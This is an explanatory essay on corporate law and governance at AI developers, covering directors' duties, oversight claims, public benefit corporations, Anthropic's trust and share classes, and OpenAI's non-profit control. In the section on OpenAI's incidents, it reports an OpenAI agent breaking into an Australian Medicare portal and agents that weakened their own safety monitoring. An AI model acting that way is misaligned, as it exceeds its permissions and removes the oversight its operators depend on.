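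Texas courts have also generally not recognised that controlling stockholders owe a broad duty to other stockholders. This matters less for Musk than for an investment fund, because he is also a director and officer of both companies.

An advance ruling on independence could help the SpaceX and Tesla committees. If a judge hears evidence and finds the members independent, stockholders generally cannot reopen the question without new facts. Supporters see this as an inexpensive way to settle an issue that otherwise takes years to litigate. But the court may rule before stockholders have seen the negotiations, which often provide the best evidence of whether a committee acted independently.

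SpaceX has further protected its directors against claims like those over xAI. Its charter broadly waives the company's claim to business opportunities, with the usual exception for those that reach a director solely through a role at the company. The waiver would make it much harder for a stockholder to sue if Musk founded another AI company.

### Sam Altman's outside holdings

Musk owns large stakes in the companies on both sides of his deals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held no stock in OpenAI when it reorganised in October 2025, but he has invested in several of its suppliers and partners, so he could profit if OpenAI overpaid them.

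The Wall Street Journal estimated in June 2024 that Altman's investments were worth at least $2.8 billion. Several of the companies have dealt with OpenAI:

- **Rain AI**, a chip start-up. OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of its chips. Altman had personally invested more than $1 million, according to Wired.
- **Reddit**, the discussion site. Altman and entities connected with him owned about 9% of it before its 2024 public offering. That May, OpenAI agreed to license its content.
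- **Helion**, a nuclear fusion company. Altman invested $375 million in 2021 and chaired its board. It discussed selling electricity to OpenAI in 2024, and he left the board in March 2026 as the two companies explored a larger arrangement.
- **Cerebras**, a chip maker in which Altman was an early investor. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing power from it.
- **Merge Labs**, a brain-interface start-up that Altman co-founded. OpenAI invested in it the same month.

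None of this proves that OpenAI paid too much. AI developers need chips and electricity, and an investor with Altman's interests was likely to back companies that sell them.

OpenAI's main safeguard is recusal. When it announced the Reddit agreement, it disclosed Altman's stake and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. Altman also stayed out of the Helion talks, according to the Journal. OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and its board's audit committee reviews potential conflicts.

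Critics doubt that recusal is enough, because the employees who negotiate in Altman's place still report to him and may know what he owns. He can also influence which technologies OpenAI needs long before anyone proposes a contract. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss him in 2023, said he had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI replied that his ownership was a temporary legal arrangement and that he did not profit from it. It transferred control of the fund in 2024. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had consistently followed the company's policies and been open about his investments.

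Altman does not control OpenAI through stock, so its disinterested directors can approve a contract with Helion or Cerebras on their own. Toner's complaint matters legally because Delaware's safe harbour applies only if those directors know about Altman's stake and his part in the deal. Outsiders have little way to check whether a private company's directors knew. SpaceX had to disclose its insiders' dealings above $120,000 when it went public, so far more is known about Musk's conflicts than about Altman's.

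## Safety decisions that cost stockholders money

Directors deciding whether to release a new AI model may disagree about whose interests should count, even if none of them has a personal stake in the decision. Delaying the release for six months of testing can cost the developer billions of dollars in sales, while much of the benefit goes to people who own none of its stock.

### What an ordinary corporation's board may do

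The business judgement rule gives the board of an ordinary corporation wide discretion to delay releasing a model. The directors must believe in good faith that waiting serves stockholders in the long run, and they can usually find reasons to think so, because a dangerous model could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of business customers. Even a judge who thinks the directors were too cautious will leave the decision alone if they informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

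Courts have ruled against directors who denied any link between their decisions and stockholder value. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Michigan's highest court ordered Ford Motor Company to pay a large dividend after Henry Ford had made clear that he wanted its profits to benefit workers and car buyers, though it still let him expand production. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founder and the chief executive of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority stockholder, to preserve the site's community-minded culture. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck it down because directors of a for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly aims at something other than stockholder value.

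A board that delays a model is therefore legally safer if it records in its minutes a reason related to the company's own prospects, even if the directors also care about the public.

### *McRitchie* and harm to the wider economy

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued in a complaint that the directors' duties to stockholders required them to consider the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy. Institutions owned about 75% of Meta's publicly traded stock, and most also own stock in many other companies. If Meta earned an extra $1 billion by doing $5 billion of damage to the rest of the economy, those investors could lose on balance. McRitchie cited press reports that Meta's own research linked Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems. He also noted that Meta spent $44 billion on stock buybacks in 2021 and pointed to only $5 billion of spending on safety.

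In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to a company's stockholders as investors in that company alone. Directors can still consider wider harm, because a company that becomes a pariah will struggle to create lasting value. They also may not knowingly break the law, even if the profit exceeds the fine.

Laster took the problem of harm to outsiders seriously but thought regulation was the better remedy, partly because companies that disliked a stricter Delaware rule could incorporate elsewhere. He also cited research by Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock on how McRitchie's rule could backfire. Investors who own several competing companies gain if those companies produce less and charge more. A duty to such investors might lead rival AI developers to slow a dangerous race, but also to stop competing on price.

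Under *McRitchie*, harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it also hurts the company. If criminals used a model to do $10 billion of damage to hospitals, and the developer expected to lose $500 million through settlements and reduced sales, the directors of an ordinary corporation could consider only the $500 million loss.

### The duty of oversight

Directors can also breach their duties by failing to pay attention. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, stockholders can prove this by showing either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for bringing serious problems to the board, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings ("red flags").

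Either claim requires bad faith, which counts as disloyalty, so a charter clause exempting directors from damages for carelessness does not protect them. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, who called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a plaintiff's suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, proceed past the first stage. Contamination in 2015 had led to widespread recalls and was linked to three deaths, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. The plaintiff used internal company records to argue that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell had pointed to its compliance with food regulations, but Jones Day's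 *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that this did not show that the board was monitoring safety. Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker.

Several more oversight claims survived in the two years after *Marchand*, and results since 2023 have been mixed, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). These claims very rarely reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps a first for a director of a listed company, Yehonatan Shiman notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

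Officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas. In a case about the drug maker Teligent, the court let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who had allegedly failed to tell the board about regulatory problems. It dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer because drug regulation was not a core part of that job, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. At an AI developer, a head of safety who hid alarming test results from the board would be exposed to similar claims.

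### Boeing's second oversight case

Boeing's directors have faced oversight claims twice. After two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the Court of Chancery let a derivative suit over aircraft safety go ahead, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements ever in such a case. Boeing's board also created an aerospace safety committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). In January 2024, a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in mid-air. Workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back.

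Boeing stockholders sued again, and Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Ninety-five pages of the complaint covered routine reports to the board, including warnings about inexperienced workers, suppliers and quality control, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. Zurn held that a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Reports of general risks that managers are already addressing may instead show that the oversight system is working.

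The plaintiffs also argued that Boeing had set production targets it could not meet safely. Zurn answered that Boeing had adjusted or delayed the targets as conditions changed, which supported the presumption of good faith. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, see this as protecting honest judgements about risk. (Their law firm represented Boeing.)

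The ruling is sensible in that directors should not be safer from liability for having asked fewer questions. But it also means that directors who hear regularly about a danger, discuss it and carry on face little risk of liability. An AI developer's board could learn every month that its release schedule was overloading the safety team, postpone one launch and keep the rest on schedule.

### What a plaintiff could make of OpenAI's incidents

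By May 2026 no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), and none appears to have done so since. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* treats the earlier cases as a model for the first AI case, which might involve incidents like those that became public in 2026.

In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

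A stockholder suing over the late notice would need to find out when the directors knew. If managers knew in June and had no procedure for telling the board, the stockholder could allege that OpenAI lacked a reporting system for one of its most serious risks. The claim would be stronger if the directors knew and kept quiet despite a legal duty to notify the authorities, because directors have no discretion to break the law. But if they had promptly ordered an investigation, the late notice would look more like a mistake than bad faith. The stockholder would also have to show that OpenAI itself lost money, but Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor.

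In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that OpenAI had disclosed 19 agent incidents. A plaintiff would call the earlier incidents red flags. After *Boeing*, the directors could reply that a company that finds, investigates and publishes its failures has a working system. The plaintiff would need something more specific, such as a memo warning the board that agents could switch off the monitoring, followed by months of inaction and a costly accident.

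Oversight claims are easiest to bring when directors have ignored a clear legal requirement, and few laws specify how safe a model must be. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, partly filled this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and making them liable to penalties if they did not follow it. A board that knowingly lets a developer ignore its own framework could therefore be letting it break the law.

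### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors have the same duty of oversight, but section 365(a) also requires them to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The section does not assign a weight to each.

The safe harbour in Section 365(b) protected the directors of MPower, the student lender, in *Drakes Landing*. Greco and Guarnera describe it as a business judgement rule written into statute. An informed and disinterested decision loses this protection only if it amounts to waste, such as giving away the company's assets for practically nothing.

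*Drakes Landing* was the first written decision on these directors' duties in a sale of control. Cook held that they do not have to pursue the best price alone. He also made the protection in section 365(b) hard to overcome. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that a stockholder who says the directors were uninformed has to allege this about all three interests. MPower's stockholders had complained only about the search for better financing. Cooley points out that the company won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance the three interests, not because its records proved that the committee had done so.

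Members of the public cannot enforce the balancing duty, because under the Delaware Code directors do not owe a person any duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. People injured by an unsafe model could still sue the company under other laws.

Under section 367, stockholders of a private company can sue over how directors balance competing interests if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

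Before Anthropic's public offering, stockholders needed 2% of the company to sue, a stake worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of its May 2026 financing. No venture firm owned more than 2% shortly before the offering, so most would have had to combine their holdings with others to sue. Amazon and Google owned enough, but both compete with Anthropic and sell it computing power. Since the listing, $2 million of stock has been enough, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50.

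The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### One release decision under both forms

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. Waiting six months for more safety work would cost it $1 billion in profit and reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. An accident would cost the company $20 billion and would cost other people $200 billion that they could never recover.

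On average, waiting saves the company $300 million in accident costs and everyone else $3 billion. Stockholders therefore lose $700 million on balance, while society as a whole gains $2.3 billion.

| What the board does | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Waits because it thinks an accident could ruin the company | Business judgement rule protects the directors | Section 365(b) protects the directors |
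| Waits for the public's sake, accepting that stockholders will lose | Breach of duty, and possibly bad faith | Section 365(b) protects the directors |
| Releases the model after considering only profit | Business judgement rule protects the directors | Breach of the balancing duty, but probably no damages |
| Releases the model after weighing profit against the danger to the public | Business judgement rule protects the directors | Section 365(b) protects the directors |
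| Releases the model knowing that this breaks the law | Breach of duty | Breach of duty |

The table assumes that the directors are informed and have no conflicts of interest. In an ordinary corporation, their reason for waiting matters a great deal. Stockholders would break even on waiting if an accident cost the company about $67 billion instead of $20 billion, and nobody can estimate that cost accurately. A board that honestly feared a loss of that size could wait without breaching its duties.

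Directors who pursue the wrong goal also face different personal risks under the two forms. In *McRitchie*, Laster reasoned that directors who deliberately do so may be acting in bad faith, in which case the charter would not protect them from damages. But under section 365(c), a public benefit corporation director without a conflict does not act disloyally or in bad faith, for the purposes of that protection, by failing to do the required balancing, unless the charter provides otherwise. So a director of an ordinary corporation who openly gives up profit for safety could face more personal risk than a director of a public benefit corporation who ignores safety for profit.

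The difference between ordinary and public benefit corporations is smaller in practice, because an ordinary board can nearly always find a business reason for caution. Public benefit status mainly lets directors state and record their real reason. It does not require them to wait, although OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule and may consider only its mission when they decide safety questions.

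### Safety as cover for a conflict

Section 365(b) does not protect a director who has a conflict of interest. Suppose a cloud company that sells its own AI models has designated two of its employees to a developer's seven-member board. They urge the board to delay the developer's new model for a year on safety grounds. The delay would be worth billions to their employer, so they have a conflict even if their fears are sincere. The other five directors can still study the evidence and decide to wait. If four directors worked for the cloud company, the defendants in a lawsuit over the delay might have to prove that it was fair to the developer.

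Suppose a developer pays $500 million for safety testing worth $200 million, and its chief executive owns the testing company. A public benefit in the charter does not justify the extra $300 million, even if the board presents the purchase as a safety measure. The chief executive must either qualify for a safe harbour under section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which applies to both ordinary and public benefit corporations, or show that the deal was fair.

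A director does not have a conflict between profit and the public benefit just because they own the company's stock. If that were enough, almost any founder on the board would have one.

### Freedom for directors, and who can hold them to account

Supporters of the public benefit corporation value the freedom it gives directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw few outside laws constraining the companies that build it. The founders wanted a company that could commit itself to safety and still earn a profit for investors. The three lawyers advised Anthropic on its structure, so they are not neutral, but their description of the board's freedom fits *Drakes Landing*. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit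 Corporations*, read that decision as giving informed, disinterested boards significant protection and flexibility.

The objection is that directors who serve three interests can defend almost any decision by pointing to one of them. A board could cite stockholders' interests to release a risky model, or humanity's interests to reject a good offer for the company, and section 365(b) would probably protect either decision. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they seldom have a reason to challenge a decision that puts their financial interests ahead of the other two. A safety campaigner could buy $2 million of stock in a listed developer and sue, but would still have to overcome section 365(b).

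Critics are right that the duty is hard to enforce. The statute allows directors to be careful but gives nobody much power to act against those who aren't. The choice of directors therefore matters more than the corporate form, which is why Anthropic added a trust that elects most of its board.

### xAI gives up the status

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require a supermajority vote to adopt or drop the status, and stockholders who objected could ask a court to value their shares. The legislature repealed both rules in 2020.

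Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under a similar Nevada law. Its stated purpose was to benefit society and the environment, and Nevada required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

xAI ended that status on 9 May 2024, after about 14 months. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of abandoning its mission for profit. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that the change appeared in state records but that xAI did not publicise it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, later found the filings. According to a CNBC report summarised on Dailymotion, xAI had never published an impact report, and Musk's own lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in court papers in May 2025.

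A listed company could hardly drop the status so quietly, because it would have to put the change to a public stockholder vote.

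## Anthropic: a trust and founders choose the board

xAI gave up its public benefit status without announcing it. Anthropic's founders wanted their company's mission to be harder to abandon, so in 2023 they let an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose some of the directors. For the public offering in November 2026, they also gave themselves a majority of the general stockholder vote. The trust and the founders now choose the whole board between them, and public investors cannot outvote either.

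### The trust since 2023

When Anthropic closed its Series C financing, it created the trust, added a special class of stock called Class T to its charter, and gave that stock to the trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. At first the trustees could choose one of the company's five directors. Their share was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain important board actions.

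*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Under the 2023 design, trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

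The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust cannot sell its stock, which pays nothing. In the prospectus, though, Anthropic wrote only that the arrangements "minimize" the trustees' exposure to its financial performance, not that they eliminate it.

The directors the trust chooses may own stock. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, has stock units covering 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering.

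The trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They lost that majority about five weeks later, in May, when Jay Kreps, another appointee, left. The draft prospectus still named only six directors. The trust had apparently chosen three of them: Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The others were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital.

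### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the share structure that Anthropic adopted for its offering:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
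| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board's seats | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic added the founders' share after the first of seven drafts of its prospectus, according to a comparison of the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter. The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much Class A stock the company issues.

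Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders cannot form a majority, for example because one has left and the other six are evenly split, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the general vote and bring the group's total to roughly 61%. Their combined economic stake is only about 13% of the outstanding stock.

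Class E gives employees votes on some changes to the structure. According to thezvi, Anthropic allocates it almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. Anthropic may expect people who give their stock away to care more about the mission. But these employees also have a reason to want a high share price, because it increases what their charities receive.

Founder control has no fixed end date. A Reuters article published by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the Class F share will disappear once most of the co-founders are no longer involved. Class E will end with it, according to thezvi. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A hostile investor could contest at most three of the seven seats in a year, so replacing a majority would take at least two annual meetings. Even two meetings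 would not be enough while the trust kept its Class T share, because the investor could not vote for the trust's directors.

### The seventh seat

According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders' votes decide those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Most other reports on the offering say the trust can choose four of the seven directors.

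Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to leave the choice of board nominees to independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. This gives the founders influence over the seat that would give the trust's three directors a majority.

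The Standard attributes the exemption to the trust's power over the board, while The Legal 500 attributes it to the Class F share. If the exemption depends on the Class F share, Anthropic would need an independent nominating committee when founder control ends, and the founders' successors in management could not sit on it.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, but this does not show that the committee or the full board must approve a new model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the board make such decisions.

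### How the trust can lose its power

Before the offering, the charter required both a 75% vote of the board and stockholder approval to change the Class T stock. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholder approval could come either from holders of 85% of the general voting power or from the founders, holders of half of the Series A preferred stock and holders of 75% of the other voting preferred stock together. The paper interprets the charter to mean that the Class T stock would otherwise last until the trust decided to convert it. The trust agreement allowed the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, to enforce the trust's terms.

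All seven co-founders and a majority of the voting stockholders must now agree to dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If the Class F share counts towards that majority, the founders already have enough votes to dissolve the trust by themselves. Otherwise, they need votes from other stockholders, because they hold only about 22% of the Class A stock.

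The second reading seems more likely. Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. thezvi also concludes that the two groups can overrule the trust together. Employees would hardly matter if the founders could do it alone. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, so they could considerably influence a vote even without Class E.

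The new rule protects the trust better against investors, because a single founder can now block its dissolution. It protects the trust less against a united group of founders, because they no longer need the consent of holders of 75% of the preferred stock.

Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder would choose most of the people who interpret them.

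### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has filled the seventh seat and is about to release a model. The trustees think the model needs six more months of testing, but all seven founders want to release it now.

1. The trustees advise the board to wait. They cannot order a delay, because the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.
2. The board takes up the question. The three directors whom the trust elects by itself want to wait, and the three whom stockholders elect want to go ahead, so the seventh director decides.
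3. If the seventh director supports the release, it goes ahead by four votes to three. The trust can try to replace that director, but the nominating committee can refuse. Replacing the other three would not help, because they already agree with the trust.
4. If the seventh director wants to wait, the board can delay the model and dismiss the chief executive if he refuses to comply. The founders cannot vote out any of the four directors in the majority.
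5. The founders can then try to dissolve the trust. If even one of them objects, the attempt fails. If all seven agree, they still have to win the stockholder vote, and a listed company normally needs weeks to hold one.

The founders might never have to finish the last step. If the trustees expected to lose the vote, they might accept two months of testing instead of six. The founders would also have reason to compromise, since a public attempt to abolish the body that guards the mission could drive away customers and safety researchers.

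The trust's position is weaker while the seventh seat is empty, because a motion to delay a release would fail on a three-to-three vote. Management could then go ahead with the release unless Anthropic's own rules require the board to approve it.

### The duties of the trust's directors

The directors whom the trust elects owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, not to the trust. If the trustees told Narasimhan to vote for a delay, he would still have to decide for himself by balancing the three interests that section 365 lists. He could give the trustees' view a lot of weight and reach the same conclusion, but he could not simply follow orders the way Porsche's designee at Zync allegedly did.

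Under the *Icahn* test, he could probably tell the trustees a good deal about the board's discussions, because the trust has the power to designate him.

Unlike the directors, the trustees owe their duties under trust law and have to serve the trust's purpose, so they can replace a director if they think someone else would protect the mission better. The new director would owe Anthropic the same duties as the old one.

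### Who controls Anthropic, legally?

The amended section 144 imposes stricter conditions on deals in which a controlling stockholder has a stake. Anthropic may well have two controlling stockholders, although no court has considered the question.

Whether the trust is a controller under the statute depends on the seventh seat. A person is a controller if they can choose a majority of the directors at their own discretion, but the trust can fill only three of the seven seats without anyone else's consent. A person is also a controller if they hold most of the votes for directors who make up a board majority. The trust probably meets that test despite the committee's veto, because it holds all the Class T votes.

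Founder LLC is probably a controlling stockholder too. The statute refers to a majority of the stock that votes generally in the election of directors, and Founder LLC appears to have one, with 50.1% of the general vote. It could argue that this vote does not give it control because it elects only three of seven directors. But it might also meet the test for holders with a third of the votes and managerial authority, since two of the founders are Anthropic's chief executive and president.

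Suppose all seven founders own a data-centre business, and Anthropic wants to buy it for $3 billion. The founders would be on both sides of the deal, so an ordinary board vote would not qualify for a safe harbour. Anthropic could appoint Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as a committee with the power to negotiate and reject the deal. If all three are disinterested and know the material facts, approval by two of them is enough for the safe harbour. The trust elected them, but that does not create a conflict because the trust has no stake in the data centres.

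Anthropic could instead make the deal conditional on a vote of disinterested stockholders. The founders' shares and the Class F share would not count. If the company used neither protection, the founders would have to prove that the price and process were fair.

The analysis is less clear if only one founder owns the business. One founder out of seven cannot direct the Class F vote, so a court might treat the purchase as an ordinary deal with an officer or director, which the disinterested directors could approve at a board meeting. But a stockholder would argue that the seven founders are a control group bound by their agreement over Founder LLC, so a careful board would still appoint the committee.

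The trust's status should matter less often because the trust has no economic rights. It could matter if Anthropic gave $500 million to a charity run by one of the trustees. Even then, a stockholder would have to show that the trust itself, not just one of its five trustees, had a material interest in the grant.

### The company's case

Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI together and have stayed together since. The company warns investors that the founders' decisions may hurt the stock. Without the Class F share, a group of investors could buy enough stock to elect the three directors the trust does not choose, and then press for faster releases. The structure also spreads the founders' power across seven people, whereas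 Elon Musk alone controls SpaceX.

The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which may reduce their personal interest in a high share price but does not eliminate it. Each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, so the 20% they could keep is worth more than $4 billion.

Anthropic has also presented the trust as more stable than OpenAI's old board. After OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that a spokesperson also said the trust could not remove the chief executive.

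That is true of the trustees, but the trust nominates a majority of the board, and a majority of the board can remove him. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible. The nominating committee's veto over the seventh director has since made one less likely, but it has also weakened the trust.

### The objections

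Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, objects that the structure gives the seven founders full power and the public no way to hold them accountable through stockholder activism, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. He slightly overstates the founders' power, because they cannot elect a board majority without the trust's cooperation. But public investors can do little if the trust and the founders agree on a bad decision. Their votes would matter mainly if the founders disagreed among themselves or someone proposed dissolving the trust.

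The trust's terms have also been hard for outsiders to judge. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) noted in May that the full details of the stockholders' power to remove the trust's authority were not public. The prospectus has since clarified the outline, but experts still disagree about what it means in practice, and buyers in the offering had only a few weeks to study it.

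Fried and Reiter mainly worry that people who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever then gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream there permanently. The directors had hurt Unilever's investors and brought about what they were trying to prevent. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's dismissal of Altman as a similar failure, and think the power to remove Anthropic's trustees reduces this risk.

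Two cases are weak evidence of how such bodies usually behave, and a dispute over where to sell ice cream has little in common with a decision to hold back a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter also wrote before the founders' share became public. They describe the override as a protection for investors, but investors can no longer use it unless every founder agrees.

Other critics expect the trust to do too little. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that if the trustees disagreed with management, they would have to make the effort to remove directors and might be unable to remove a majority. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could have helped to find people who believe in the mission but could also have produced trustees who are reluctant to oppose the founders.

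The trust's choice of directors gives some idea of how the trustees see their role. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its current appointees include people who have run a streaming service and a drug company. They may be better than a safety researcher at questioning a chief executive or overseeing a company of Anthropic's size, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a new model was dangerous.

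## OpenAI: a non-profit controls the company

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only some of Anthropic's directors. The charity has no stockholders, so its directors must serve its mission, and state officials can hold them accountable if they neglect it.

### What a charity's directors owe

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, so nobody owns shares in it. Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, stresses that the founding certificate also rules out private gain as a purpose.

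A charity's directors owe duties of care and loyalty, as other directors do. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, they owe these duties to the non-profit, its mission and the public it serves. They can pursue profit only as a means to the mission, whereas an ordinary corporation's directors can protect the public as a means to long-term profit. A charity's directors would breach their duty if they sold a safety laboratory because the price was high, without considering how the sale would affect the mission.

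The public cannot vote these directors out, so a state's attorney general acts on its behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits incorporated there. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general protects charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Either attorney general can investigate the directors and take them to court.

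### The capped-profit company

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large AI models require. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had put in more than $13 billion by 2024. Its returns were capped at 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Profits above the investors' caps would go to the non-profit.

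The non-profit ran the subsidiary through a management company it owned outright. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors accepted this when they invested, so the directors did not have to balance investors' interests against the public's.

The charity did little besides control the business. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, cautioned that people can't tell from such figures whether the products themselves serve humanity.

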